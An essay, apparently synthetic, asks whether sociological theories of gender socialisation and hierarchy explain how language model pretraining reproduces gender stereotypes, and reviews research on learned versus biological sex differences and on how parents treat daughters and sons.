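# Socialisation, Gender Hierarchy and Language Models: Does the Sociological Account Explain What Pretraining Does?

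## What is being compared when pretraining is called socialisation?

Socialisation is the process by which people learn the norms and roles of their society from others and come to treat them as their own. Sociologists and feminist theorists have used the idea to explain why women and men tend to behave differently, and why the differences so often leave men with more power. In the 2020s some sociologists began to apply the word to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, much of it from societies that rank men above women, and the models reproduce gender stereotypes from that writing. It is unclear whether the idea of socialisation explains how this happens or only gives it a familiar name.

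### Socialisation, norms and hierarchy

Berger and Luckmann (1966), in *The Social Construction of Reality*, define socialisation as the "comprehensive and consistent induction of an individual" into the world of a society or a sector of it. They divide it into two stages. Primary socialisation makes a child a member of society. Secondary socialisation is any later process that brings an already socialised person into a new sector, as when a recruit learns how soldiers talk and behave. The people and institutions that socialise someone are called agents of socialisation. The family is the first, followed by schools, friends and the media. The boundaries between stages are partly conventional. The sociologist of science Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, counts three stages, keeping the last for higher education and specialised work, and admits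 that the division is somewhat arbitrary.

The standard illustration of how a child learns a norm from other people is Berger and Luckmann's example of spilt soup. The child first grasps that mother is angry now, and then that she is angry whenever soup spills. The child then finds that father, grandmother and older sister take the same view, and eventually concludes that one does not spill soup, where "one" means everybody, including the child. Sociologists call this imagined everybody the generalised other. The child has now internalised the norm, meaning that it accepts the norm as its own and will follow it with nobody watching.

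Two conditions in that account matter for any comparison with a machine. Children take over the attitudes of people they are emotionally attached to, and Berger and Luckmann hold that no internalisation occurs without this identification. Children also have no choice of parents, so they take in their parents' world as the only one there is and hold it more firmly than anything they learn later. The comparison is still tempting because Berger and Luckmann, in the same pages, call language "the most important content and the most important instrument of socialization".

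A gender norm is a shared expectation about how women or men should behave, which other people uphold by approving or disapproving. Their rewards and punishments are called sanctions. *Gendered Social Norms, Exceptions, and Sanctions*, a study of child and maternal nutrition in Nigeria, includes both positive and negative sanctions. It also looks for exceptions, the circumstances in which a group lets someone depart from the norm. *Gender norms and social norms* (Cislaghi and Heise, 2019) traces theory about social norms largely to social psychology, and work on gender norms to feminist scholars who wanted to counter inequality and addressed questions of power from the start.

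Preschools offer an everyday example of socialisation. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, teachers let boys be loud and lie down during circle time, but ask girls to use indoor voices and sit up straight. The teacher doesn't have to state a rule, and may be unaware of applying one. After enough corrections, a girl lowers her voice without being asked.

So far this is only a difference between girls and boys. A hierarchy is a lasting ranking of social groups by power, status or resources, and a norm contributes to one when it gives one group more of something worth having, such as room to speak or control over another person. Dressing boys in blue and girls in pink need not do that, but other lessons do. *Whatever Happened to Socialization?* (Guhin, Calarco and Miller-Idriss, 2021) describes research by the sociologist Heidi Gansen, who watched how preschool teachers responded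 to romantic play, bodily displays and unwanted touching. Gansen concluded that children learned from those responses that "boys have gendered power over girls' bodies", and then acted on the lesson among themselves. When a ranking passes in this way from one generation or period to the next, sociologists say it is reproduced. Guhin and colleagues call socialisation a key mechanism of social reproduction, though many sociologists have stopped using the term "socialisation".

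### Millett's claim

The American feminist writer Kate Millett gave one of the plainest statements of the sociological claim about gender in *Theory of Sexual Politics*, the second chapter of *Sexual Politics* (1970). She uses "politics" for any arrangement in which one group controls another, and argues that relations between the sexes are political in this sense. In her account, force and consent both sustain this arrangement, and society obtains consent through socialisation.

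In Millett's account, socialisation shapes temperament, role and status. Temperament is personality, and families and schools encourage aggression, intelligence and force in boys, and passivity, ignorance and docility in girls. Role is the division of activity, which assigns housework and infant care to women and the rest of human achievement to men. Status is rank. The three reinforce each other, since people with higher status tend to take roles of mastery, largely because others first encouraged them to develop a dominant temperament.

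Millett argues that differences in role and temperament between the sexes have "essentially cultural, rather than biological, bases". On her account, children learn these differences mostly from their parents' example and admonition, and peers, schools and media then reinforce them. The conditioning is also self-reinforcing. Adults expect boys to be aggressive and so encourage aggression, the boys become more aggressive, and the adults take this as proof that aggression is part of male nature.

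The theory claims that culture produces the differences, that people learn them, and that the learned traits suit the dominant group. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another. A reader could accept that girls learn to be docile, for example, and still doubt that their docility does much to keep men in power, compared with wages, law or violence. Millett called the theory tentative and imperfect, and it rests on what psychologists and clinicians believed in the 1960s. Still, it offers a practical hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* (2008) describes the argument that if women and men have merely learned their roles, they can unlearn them, which makes a more equal society possible.

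Written text was an agent of socialisation long before computers processed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on children's books that cast males as adventurers and leaders and females as helpers and followers. When publishers tried genderless characters, parents reading aloud tended to give them a gender, usually masculine, but made the caring and helpful characters feminine. The children therefore received an adult's interpretation along with the text.

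### Pretraining, base models and post-training

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words, and *Is Language Social Action?* (Castelle, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at about 100,000 of them. To write a sentence, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model starts with random settings, called weights. Software feeds it a passage, has it guess the next token, compares the guess with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The software repeats this across a huge collection of text, called the corpus. No person needs to mark the guesses, because the passage already contains the answer. If many passages in the corpus mention a nurse and go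 on with "she", training on each one shifts the weights slightly towards "she" after "nurse", and the model ends up with an association, a learned statistical link between an occupation and a pronoun.

A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since the corpus also contains lists of questions. Post-training then uses chosen examples and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant. Castelle reports that developers pretrained the first ChatGPT on text in dozens of languages and millions of lines of code, then trained it further on tens of thousands of dialogues written by people. Developers also have people judge a model's answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, argues that human judgement at this stage reshapes how models reproduce inequality,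 and that commercial aims do much to steer it. What a chatbot writes about nurses is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of what pretraining did.

Sociologists disagree about whether any of this amounts to socialisation. Echániz Jiménez (2025), in *The Role of Ai's Linguistic Habitus in Reproducing and Combating Social Inequalities*, calls models "socialized agents that internalize and reproduce existing social structures". Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, look for a habitus in chatbots' output. Habitus is Pierre Bourdieu's word for the lasting dispositions that a position in society gives a person. Collins grants that the machines now undergo something much closer to the human process than earlier ones did, but denies that learning from the internet is socialisation. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) rejects treating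 models as agents at all.

### Three questions, and what would answer them

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: why the text has hierarchical content (content), how a model takes up that content (uptake), and why what the model took up then shows in its behaviour (behaviour). An account that answers one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, if someone photocopies a 1950s etiquette manual for wives, the sociology of gender can explain much about why the manual reads as it does, but not how the photocopier reproduced it, which is a matter of light and toner.

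Unlike a photocopier, a language model generalises to sentences nobody has written, which is why the uptake question is worth asking. But the photocopier example shows that, to explain pretraining, the sociological account must identify a mechanism that operates in both the child and the model, and must correctly predict what happens when part of that mechanism changes. Similar results are not enough, because a person who grew up in 1960 and a model trained on newspapers from 1960 might both write "she" after "nurse" through entirely different processes.

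Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, make the same general point about knowledge, that a machine can reach human-like success by means that are not human-like. One of their examples is an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, and models succeeded about a year later. They credit the success to new human writing about the puzzle, or to corrections by hand, and deny that the models had become better at reasoning. But both the text and the models had changed in the meantime, so the correct answers alone don't show which explanation is right. Testing this would require varying the text while holding everything else constant.

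The sociological account fits the content of training data well, because people wrote the text. The proposed mechanism is that writers who have internalised gender norms express them, and that editors and readers reward writing that fits those norms. If so, text from periods or places with different norms should differ in the matching direction. Sampling complicates this. Trott's *What "language" is a language model a model of?* describes training data as a biased sample of language, and a corpus may over-represent some writers' norms and leave out others'. A corpus also contains plenty of writing against the gender hierarchy. Millett's chapter is free to read online, and a web corpus may well include it.

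Uptake is hard to test because a purely statistical account also predicts that changing the training text will change a model's behaviour. In a training-data intervention, researchers change the text, retrain the model and measure the effect. If evening out the pronouns in a corpus weakens the model's stereotypes, the text was a cause, but both accounts predict that result. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, traces harmful bias to the basic design of these systems, with no appeal to social learning. More informative tests would use predictions on which the accounts differ. If models take up norms as children do, it should matter who is speaking as well as how often, early lessons should be harder to dislodge than late ones, and approval or disapproval should have some effect. If frequency and context in the text account for everything,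 models resemble children only in outcome. Amplification, where a model's output is more skewed than its training text, is a further test, because simple copying would not produce it.

Behaviour needs a separate answer because people and models can both carry something they do not display. A man may follow a norm he privately thinks absurd because he fears ridicule, while another man has internalised it and follows it even when alone. Sociologists distinguish the two by removing the sanctions and seeing whether the behaviour continues. The nearest equivalent for a model is to compare the base model with its post-trained version on tasks where the stereotype could appear without a question about gender. A base model that writes "she" after "nurse" may only be producing likely text, which is all its training rewarded. To improve on that explanation, the sociological account would have to predict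 where the stereotype appears, where it stays hidden, and whether it survives correction.

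## How is socialisation supposed to keep a hierarchy in place, and is it enough?

Connell (2009), in *Gender*, reports that in 2007 women ran ten of the world's 500 largest companies and held 17.5 per cent of the seats in the world's parliaments. Women earned less than men in every country, with incomes at 81 per cent of men's in Sweden, 63 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in Mexico. People in this hierarchy retire and die, and newcomers take up much the same positions. Socialisation theorists say this happens because each generation trains the next to fit those positions and find them reasonable. Other sociologists think childhood training matters less than it seems, and that the hierarchy persists mainly because of wealth and force, or because adults keep one another in place day by day.

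### The steps, with housework as the example

Housework is a useful case because it is ordinary and unpaid, and it takes time away from paid work. Connell notes that in every contemporary society with statistics on it, women do most of the cleaning and cooking and almost all the care of babies. A girl and her brother might grow up in a household that divides the work this way.

Socialisation starts when people treat girls and boys differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which parents, describing their babies a day after birth, called the boys strong and alert and the girls soft and delicate. The imaginary parents give their daughter a toy kitchen and their son a truck, and may intend nothing by it.

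The girl also learns by observation and imitation. She sees her mother come home from work and cook while her father reads. She does not need a rule, because she can see who does what and knows which parent people expect her to resemble. She plays at cooking, and later she helps with it.

Other people's responses to what she does are sanctions. Her grandmother calls her a treasure for clearing the table. Her brother gets no such praise, and an uncle laughs at him when he puts on an apron. Connell describes sanctions ranging from smiles and good marks to frowns, beatings and prison, but most that matter here are small and frequent.

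After some years the girl has internalised the norm. Living alone as a student, she feels uneasy about a dirty kitchen and embarrassed if a visitor sees it. An equally dirty kitchen hardly bothers her brother.

In the fifth step, a habit comes to look like a fact of nature. By thirty the woman cooks faster than her husband and notices mess sooner, so it seems sensible for her to do the work. Because she does it, she takes a job with shorter hours. His pay then rises faster than hers, so it becomes sensible to put his job first. By then it is true that she is better at running a home and that he earns more. *Doing Gender* (West and Zimmerman, 1987) summarises a study of American households by the sociologist Sarah Berk, in which wives did the vast majority of housework and childcare even when they had paid jobs, and both spouses tended to call the arrangement fair. Wives did more in households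 that needed more work done, but the amount husbands did was unrelated to the need.

Finally, the couple have children, who watch them. The woman praises her own daughter for clearing the table, and the sequence begins again.

In theory this system stabilises itself, and each step is plausible, but it has two gaps. One is that the first four steps explain how people are sorted into tasks, but not why housework should bring less money or less say than other work. A society could train its daughters to cook and then pay cooks more than lawyers.

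The other gap is in explaining how a norm survives small losses in each generation. Suppose nine in ten daughters of women who hold the norm adopt it, and no one acquires it any other way. After five generations, only about 59 per cent (0.9^5) of the descendants in the female line would still hold it. For a norm to last for centuries, either parents and schools must pass it on very accurately, or something other than childhood teaching must keep restoring it. Much of the dispute among theorists is about what restores it.

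### What the child acquires

Socialisation theorists disagree about what passes from one generation to the next. Social learning theorists think it is behaviour, which children learn through reward and example. Parents who want to raise their children differently find it hard because they control only some of the rewards and examples, and the rest come from friends, schools, toys and stories.

Nancy Chodorow, an American sociologist who drew on psychoanalysis, thought this too simple. In *The Reproduction of Mothering* (1978) she argued that children acquire a type of personality in infancy because a woman looks after them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her argument, a mother tends to identify more with a daughter than with a son. Without meaning to, she encourages her son to separate from her, and he develops a firm sense of where he ends and other people begin.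 She discourages the same separation in her daughter, whose boundaries stay more flexible. As an adult, the son finds detachment easy and puts his own interests first. The daughter is closely attuned to the needs of others, sometimes at the expense of her own. This makes her more strongly motivated to look after children, and the pattern repeats when she becomes a mother.

This account explains why many women want to do the caring and feel it as part of themselves, which reward and imitation don't readily explain. It also suggests a remedy. Chodorow argued that if fathers shared the care of infants equally, both sexes would grow up able to be separate from others without being cold.

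But Chodorow's explanation relies heavily on personality formed in childhood, and Connell doubts that it matters so much. Research has shown that men can "mother" perfectly well, and Connell suggests that few do so for reasons that may be economic. Connell describes paid leave for fathers in Scandinavia as a successful reform. This counts against Chodorow's explanation, because if a change in the rules about pay alters what grown men do, the personalities they formed in childhood cannot have been the main obstacle. By 1994 Chodorow herself had accepted that adult personalities do not divide neatly into a male type and a female type.

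Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist whose idea of habitus appeared earlier, argued that people learn the hierarchy as bodily habits and as categories of perception. His best-known treatment of gender, *Masculine Domination* (1998), draws on fieldwork among the Kabyle, a Berber people of Algeria. At the olive harvest, Kabyle men knocked the fruit down with poles and women stooped to gather it from the ground. A man of honour stood straight and looked others in the face, while a respectable woman kept her eyes lowered. A child who grows up among these movements learns a set of paired opposites (high and low, outside and inside, straight and bent) and that one side of each pair is male and better. The child comes to stand, walk and judge by this principle without anyone having to state it.

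Bourdieu calls the result symbolic violence, which means domination that the people it harms accept as natural, without weighing the matter, because they have only the dominant group's categories to think with. He gives the example of a survey in which most French women wanted a husband taller and older than themselves, and felt this as a matter of taste. West and Zimmerman discuss the same pattern, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman. Men and women overlap a good deal in size and strength, but if the man in nearly every couple is the larger and older one, he will be the one ready to open a jar or offer the experience a decision needs. Couples' private preferences then give them and their children daily evidence that men are stronger and wiser.

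Bourdieu's account goes further than social learning in explaining how a hierarchy can survive without much open coercion. The habitus, a person's set of dispositions, forms under particular social conditions and works smoothly while they last, so stability depends on both the dispositions and the conditions. It is hard to tell when the account is wrong, because it can treat women who complain about an arrangement as having seen through it and women who don't as subject to symbolic violence. An observer needs independent evidence that contented people are mistaken about their interests, and critics have often asked where Bourdieu got his. Guhin and colleagues object instead that his concepts are meant to be used together, and that researchers who borrow "habitus" alone lose much of its purpose.

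### If power comes first

In Millett's account, women learn traits that suit a subordinate position. The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon reverses the order of explanation, holding that women are already subordinate and that people train girls and boys differently because of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, "dominance" is prior to "difference", and socialisation is one expression of power.

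MacKinnon locates that power in sexuality. She argues that men treat women as objects for satisfying men's desires, and she defines masculinity as sexual dominance and femininity as sexual submission. She doesn't claim that either sex is born this way. In her view, pornography teaches men to find women's submission exciting and teaches everyone that women want to submit, and men then impose this version of sexuality on women, sometimes by force. Because the definitions of "man" and "woman" already contain the ranking, genders in her sense could not be equal, and ending the hierarchy would end the genders too.

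MacKinnon's account calls for very different remedies from Millett's. If learned traits produce the ranking, as Millett thought, better schools and different toys should weaken it. MacKinnon thought the ranking produces the traits, so even a generation of assertive girls would grow up to meet the same employers, husbands and courts, and many of them would learn to give way as adults. She therefore put her effort into law, particularly restrictions on pornography.

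Two of the cases in Connell are relevant to this disagreement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a few families in Kazakhstan seized most public assets and the majority fell into poverty. Jakob Rigi's ethnography describes working-class parents who still believed in education and hard work, and children who saw that neither was rewarded any longer. Young men went into crime or security work, and young women into prostitution or jobs that traded on their sexuality. Gender relations became harsher within a few years, but not because parents had taught their children to want this. In Nicaragua, cuts to public services after 1990 pushed single mothers in the town of Matagalpa into whatever paid work they could find. Julie Cupples, who interviewed them, suggests that they gradually came to see breadwinning as part of motherhood, so their idea of motherhood changed after their behaviour had.

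These cases fit the view that material conditions can override childhood lessons. They give less support to MacKinnon's narrower claim that the power in question is sexual at its root, since the first change in both places was economic. Critics also object that her definition treats one group's experience as everyone's. They point out that during slavery in the United States, white people regarded black women as always sexually available and white women as pure, so sexual objectification was not a condition that all women shared.

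Another problem with putting power first is that power has to operate through people. A husband who expects his wife to cook and a wife who sees the expectation as fair have both learned these attitudes, and MacKinnon's own account of pornography is an account of learning. She adds a reason for the first of the six steps, and a reason to doubt that changing what people are taught would be enough.

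### Holding one another to account

West and Zimmerman object that socialisation theory ends its account of gender too early. In the version they taught in the 1970s, a child acquired a gender by about the age of five, which was then fixed, much like the child's sex. They argue that people have to keep producing gender in front of others for the rest of their lives.

They distinguish three things that people often conflate in ordinary speech. Sex is a classification by agreed biological criteria, such as genitals or chromosomes. Sex category is the class that others assign a person to in daily life, based on clothes, hair and voice, since the biological criteria are normally hidden. Gender is the work of managing one's conduct in light of what people consider proper for that category. People feel pressure to do this work because of accountability. Others may at any time comment on what someone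 does, ask for an explanation or disapprove, and their reason may be that she is a woman or he is a man. People design their actions with this in mind, often to avoid giving anyone a reason to remark on them.

An example from the 1940s shows how this works on somebody who has plainly not learned to be passive. A young woman engineer designed an aeroplane. By custom, the designer went up on the first flight and then gave a dinner for the men who had built the plane. Her colleagues urged her not to risk the flight. She flew, gave the dinner and paid for it, and left after the first round of toasts, "like a lady". She had the temperament and skills of an engineer, but her colleagues still judged her as a woman. West and Zimmerman find the same pressure on women doctors, whose colleagues question their medical competence because they are women, while others doubt their commitment as wives and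 mothers because they practise medicine.

On this view, when Berk's couples divide the chores, they produce a wife and a husband as well as clean clothes and meals. That would explain why the division depends so little on who has the time. It also explains how the hierarchy survives when individuals don't comply. If a woman refuses to do gender in the expected way, people question her character or motives rather than the arrangement. When women and men do comply, and doing so involves dominance for men and deference for women, the social order looks like a sensible response to natural differences.

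Accountability provides the correction that the arithmetic showed was needed. A daughter who never adopted the norm about kitchens can still find, at thirty, that visitors blame her and not her husband for the state of the house, so the pressure on her depends little on how well her mother taught her.

People can blame a woman for breaking gender norms only if they know what those norms are. West and Zimmerman accept that members of a society have to learn the categories and skills involved, and they cite research on preschool children by the sociologist Spencer Cahill. Cahill found that adults treat small children either as a "baby", which is an insult, or as a "big girl" or "big boy". Children therefore claim a gender to stop being a baby. One boy, not yet five, was trying to undo the clasp of a necklace when an aide asked whether he wanted to put it on. He said that it was for girls. She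 told him that kings wore such things and that he could pretend to be a king. "I'm not a king. I'm a boy," he answered. He had begun to police his own behaviour to protect a claim that others could challenge.

The theory therefore keeps socialisation but changes its role. Children learn how others will judge them, and this continuing judgement accounts for much of what theorists had attributed to traits fixed in childhood.

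### Rank from beliefs about competence

Expectation states theory, a research programme in social psychology, gives a more exact account of how rank appears among adults. The sociologist Joseph Berger (not the Peter Berger of *The Social Construction of Reality*) developed it with colleagues from the 1960s, and Cecilia Ridgeway later applied it to gender. It starts with a group that has a shared task, such as a jury. Each member forms expectations, usually without noticing, about how useful everyone's contributions will be. Those expectations affect who gets asked for an opinion, who offers one, how the others rate it, and who backs down in a disagreement. People who start with a small advantage therefore get more chances to look capable, and by the end of the meeting the group has a ranking that seems to reflect merit.

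When group members know little about one another, they rely on what the theory calls status characteristics. These are attributes, such as gender or occupation, that people in a culture associate with greater or lesser ability. A characteristic has an effect when group members differ in it or think it is relevant to the task.

In the standard experiment, two people who cannot see each other judge a series of patterns, deciding which contains more white. There is no right answer. Each makes a first choice, learns what the partner supposedly chose, and then makes a final choice. The experimenters arrange for the partner to disagree most of the time, and count how often the participant holds firm. The theory gives the chance of holding firm as

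P(stay) = m + q(e_self − e_other)

where e_self and e_other are the participant's expectations of their own ability and the partner's. The term m is how often people in that setting stick to their choice when they expect equal ability, and q measures how much a difference in expectations matters there. If a participant expects the partner to be the abler of the two, the bracket is negative and the participant gives way more often.

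The theory leads to predictions about gender that a theory of fixed traits does not. In a group of only women, gender gives nobody an advantage. In a mixed group with a neutral task, men should have a modest advantage, which should grow if people think of the task as a man's job and shrink or pass to the women if they think of it as a woman's job. The same woman should therefore be more or less forceful depending on the company and the task, whereas someone who had simply learned to be docile would be docile everywhere. A defender of social learning could reply that girls learn when to be docile as well as how, but would then be conceding that cues in the situation explain much of their behaviour.

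The belief can also affect a member who doesn't agree with it. If she thinks most people hold it, she expects resistance if she takes charge. Ridgeway uses this to explain why hierarchy persists after the conditions that produced it have gone. In *Framed by Gender* (2011), she argues that people bring old beliefs about women and men into new kinds of workplace, use gender as a quick way to work out how to deal with one another, and so build the old ranking into organisations that have no history of it.

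Ridgeway proposed that a difference in resources can create the beliefs. If one group is richer, its members tend to be better equipped in encounters with the other group and to take the lead. Both sides conclude that members of the richer group are more capable, and they take that belief into their next encounter. This fills the first gap in the six steps by giving a reason why people value one category, and the work they associate with it, above another. But the theory covers a narrower range of situations. It works best for groups with a shared goal and explains less about a violent marriage, in which nobody is trying to find out whose contribution is most useful.

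### People who do not conform

All these accounts depend on people going along with the norms to some degree. Sociologists have argued since at least 1961 about whether the theory of socialisation overstates how easily people do so. That year the American sociologist Dennis Wrong published "The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology". The paper criticised the school of Talcott Parsons, then the dominant American theorist, for whom socialisation meant learning the attitudes a person needs to function in a role.

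In *Přesocializovaná koncepce člověka v moderní sociologii*, a Czech translation of his article, Wrong (2007) starts from Thomas Hobbes's question of why people don't use force and fraud on each other whenever it suits them. Sociologists had answered that people internalise norms and want others to approve of them. Wrong thought this answer was so complete that it eliminated the question. If norms shape people completely, they can't explain violence, rebellion or the everyday sense of being made to do something.

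Wrong blamed a change in the meaning of "internalise". Sociologists had borrowed the idea from Freud, for whom a person who has internalised a norm will feel guilty about breaking it but may still break it. They had come to use the word for both accepting a norm and obeying it, which left out the inner conflict. Freud had also thought that many people behave well only because they fear detection. In Wrong's view, his colleagues had underrated how much conformity comes from coercion, and had overlooked bodily desire, material interest and the wish for power. He concluded that a human being is "a social though never a fully socialized creature".

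A woman who does all the cooking may think the arrangement unjust and keep to it only because she cannot afford to leave. Attributing her conduct to socialisation would overstate how much socialisation explains.

Connell goes further and writes that "the socialization model should be abandoned". She gives four reasons. The model assumes that each society has one set of norms, when conquest, migration and inequality have left most societies with several, and it treats the dominant pattern as the one everybody accepts. It treats learning gender as acquiring traits, although psychologists find that differences between women and men in most traits are slight compared with the variation within each sex. It treats the learner as passive. And it allows for learning only towards the norm, so it cannot explain a teenager who suddenly rejects her parents' values.

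Connell's evidence on the third point comes largely from researchers who spent time in schools. Barrie Thorne watched American primary school pupils set up divisions between girls and boys in the playground, break them, joke about them and try out the other side. Stephen Frosh and colleagues interviewed boys aged eleven to fourteen in twelve London schools, and found that they all recognised an ideal of toughness, sporting skill and heterosexuality which most of them did not live up to. The boys criticised some of their peers as too tough and rejected others as effeminate. Connell concludes that children mainly learn how gender relations work and how to find their way among them. She calls this gender competence, and a boy can have it without living up to the ideal.

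Competence explains how a hierarchy lasts better than belief does, because it is a weaker requirement. A hierarchy that needed everyone's sincere agreement would be fragile, whereas a good deal of private scepticism is survivable as long as most people know what will happen to them if they break the rules.

Resistance can also help keep a hierarchy in place. Paul Willis, whose study Guhin and colleagues discuss, described working-class "lads" in an English school who mocked their teachers and refused to work. Their defiance protected them from feeling like failures, but it also helped send them into the same working-class jobs as their fathers.

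### What defenders of the concept keep

Sociologists took the criticism seriously. Guhin and colleagues searched thirteen journals from 1912 onwards, found 708 articles that used the word "socialisation" or a variant, and showed that its use rose and fell at about the same time as Parsons's reputation. The decline had political as well as theoretical causes. In the 1960s some writers explained poverty by the values that poor families passed on to their children, and opponents replied that this blamed people for the results of racism and the hoarding of resources. Millett's theory is open to a similar objection, because attributing women's lower rank to what they have learned can make it sound like their own shortcoming.

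Guhin and colleagues reply that most of the objections apply to Parsons, not to socialisation. They add that Parsons was subtler than his reputation, since he thought socialisation could fail and that other people's control would then have to make up for it. They give up the picture of a child who absorbs a culture whole, but keep the idea that a newcomer enters a social world "not entirely of your own choosing" and has little control over it. Children improvise, but others supply the materials and set the penalties. They argue that words such as "negotiation" hide this imbalance.

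Their other main reply is that the rival theories describe how adults hold one another to account, or which beliefs a jury brings into the room, but don't explain how those adults came to share the standards and beliefs. West and Zimmerman's use of Cahill supports this. *Socialization* (2023), an overview of classic and contemporary work, likewise argues that the concept, despite its reputation for being static and outdated, still helps to explain how people come to act and think as they do.

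This defence is sound, but it supports a more modest claim than the theory of the 1950s did. It establishes that every account of gender hierarchy needs some learning, but not that the learning produces the ranking or that undoing the learning would end it. Socialisation explains fairly well why people recognise the ranking, can act in accordance with it and, in many cases, find it fair. To explain why one gender ranks above the other, and why the ranking recovers when socialisation fails, a theorist has to bring in unequal resources, coercion and the continuing judgement of other people.

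### How much of this is in writing

The theories differ in where they locate the hierarchy, and so in how much of it a learner could get from text alone. A learner could get the most under expectation states theory, which locates the hierarchy in beliefs about who is good at what. People constantly put these beliefs into words, in job references, novels, jokes and criticism of those jokes. The learner needs only to work out what most people think, and a large body of text is well suited to showing that. But text leaves out the group working on a task, where these beliefs determine who gets listened to.

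Social learning theorists would also expect text to convey a good deal of what socialisation teaches, because it describes women and men doing different things and other people praising or mocking them for it. The record is patchy, though, because writers seldom mention what they take for granted, such as their mother cooking dinner.

West and Zimmerman also point out that much of accountability is talk, in which people describe, explain and excuse what they have done. They note that English speakers add a qualifier for exceptions, as in "female doctor" or "male nurse". A great deal of writing is also this kind of account, so the norm leaves traces in text where somebody departed from it, while conduct that met the norm goes unremarked. A learner that only counted how often "female" appears next to "doctor" could draw the wrong conclusion, but one that also learned when writers specify a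 doctor's sex could infer what they assume the rest of the time.

Yet West and Zimmerman also doubt that anyone could learn to do gender from writing. They discuss Agnes, the subject of a 1967 case study by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Agnes was a transsexual woman who had to learn as an adult what other women had learned as girls. Books and magazines on feminine behaviour were available to her, but West and Zimmerman call such sources "necessarily incomplete" because the right conduct depends on the occasion and no list can cover every occasion. Agnes learned from hearing her fiancé criticise other women that she should not sunbathe on the front lawn, insist on having her own way or claim equality with men. A transcript of his remarks would have conveyed much of the content, but it would not have given her anything to lose by getting it wrong.

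The paired opposites that Bourdieu found among the Kabyle are common in ordinary vocabulary, where people call arguments hard or soft and positions high or low, so a learner could pick up the categories and their link with gender from text. But text can only describe the lowered eyes and the stoop, and Bourdieu thought that the lesson lasted in the body. Guhin and colleagues report that linguists and anthropologists have also moved away from treating language as the main model of culture or its primary mechanism. Gesture, setting and physical contact convey meanings that words only accompany.

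If Chodorow is right, the process that matters happens between a baby and the person holding it, and almost none of it appears in text. A learner could still acquire the results secondhand by reading how adults write about their attachments. It would then associate women with care without having the kind of personality that, in her theory, makes women want to provide care.

MacKinnon's view implies a different kind of limit. A learner could absorb a detailed picture of dominance and submission from texts such as pornography, court judgments and advice columns. But on her view, that picture is an effect of power that exists outside the texts, in force and in money, including a husband's control of the bank account. Removing the picture from a body of text would leave that power in place, and the people living under it would go on writing texts that reflect it.

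Wrong and Connell raise the question of dissent. A learner could pick up written arguments against the hierarchy along with the hierarchy itself, but reading would not give it a reason of its own to resist, such as hunger, desire or resentment at being told to clear the table. Wrong accused his colleagues of inventing a thoroughly socialised being. A learner that had only text, and no wants that conflicted with what it read, would in one respect be closer to that being than any person has ever been.

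## Are gender differences learned rather than biological?

When Millett argued in 1970 that differences in temperament and role between the sexes come from culture, few studies existed that could test her claim. Psychologists have since observed thousands of parents with their children and studied girls who had unusual hormone levels before birth, while economists have compared women and men across dozens of countries. The results suggest that upbringing and biology both contribute, in proportions that vary from trait to trait.

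### How big the differences are

Psychologists usually express a difference between two groups as Cohen's d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. The values of d below come from *Early androgen exposure and human gender development*, a review by Hines, Constantinescu and Spencer (2015). The last column converts them into probabilities, assuming that scores in both sexes follow bell curves of the same width.

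| Characteristic | Higher on average | d | Chance that a random member of the higher-scoring sex outscores a random member of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for boys' typical toys and games | Boys | 1.8 to 2.8 | 90 to 98% |
| Height | Men | 2.0 | 92% |
| Rotating a 3D shape in the mind | Men | 0.9 | 74% |
| Physical aggression | Men | 0.2 to 1.0 | 56 to 76% |
| Empathy | Women | 0.2 to 1.0 | 56 to 76% |
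| Verbal fluency | Women | 0.3 | 58% |

Most psychological differences are much smaller than the difference in height, and many are close to zero. Children's play is an exception, which is one reason so much of the research is about toys.

### How parents treat daughters and sons

Millett thought that children learn gender mostly from their parents. Researchers have tested this by checking whether parents treat girls and boys differently. The best-known meta-analysis of these studies is by the psychologists Hugh Lytton and David Romney (1991). According to *Moderators of Gender Effects on Parents' Talk to Their Children* (Leaper, Anderson and Sanders, 1998), they combined 158 North American studies covering 19 areas of upbringing, including warmth, strictness and encouragement to achieve, and found a significant difference in only one area. Parents encouraged activities typical of the child's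 sex, and fathers did so more than mothers.

Textbooks cited this as evidence that parents have little influence on gender. Leaper and colleagues thought this conclusion premature, because the categories were broad and many of the studies relied on questionnaires, in which parents can understate differences in how they treat sons and daughters. They used only studies in which researchers had observed parents talking. Across 25 studies, mothers talked more to daughters than to sons (d = 0.29), and across 11 studies they gave daughters more praise, agreement and other supportive speech (d = 0.22).

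In *Gender-Differentiated Parenting Revisited*, Endendijk, Groeneveld and colleagues (2016) pooled 126 observational studies of parental control, covering 15,034 families. Controlling behaviour included hitting, grabbing and shaming, while supporting a child's autonomy included explaining a rule or offering a choice. Parents were slightly more controlling with boys (d = 0.08), which means a randomly chosen boy would have more controlling parents than a randomly chosen girl about 52 times in 100. The difference in autonomy support (d = 0.03) was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

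Children's own behaviour might explain even that small difference. Boys are more disruptive on average, and twin studies have found that disruptive children provoke harsher reactions from their parents. But Endendijk and colleagues found the largest difference in control (0.16) among children under two, when girls and boys differ less in how difficult they are.

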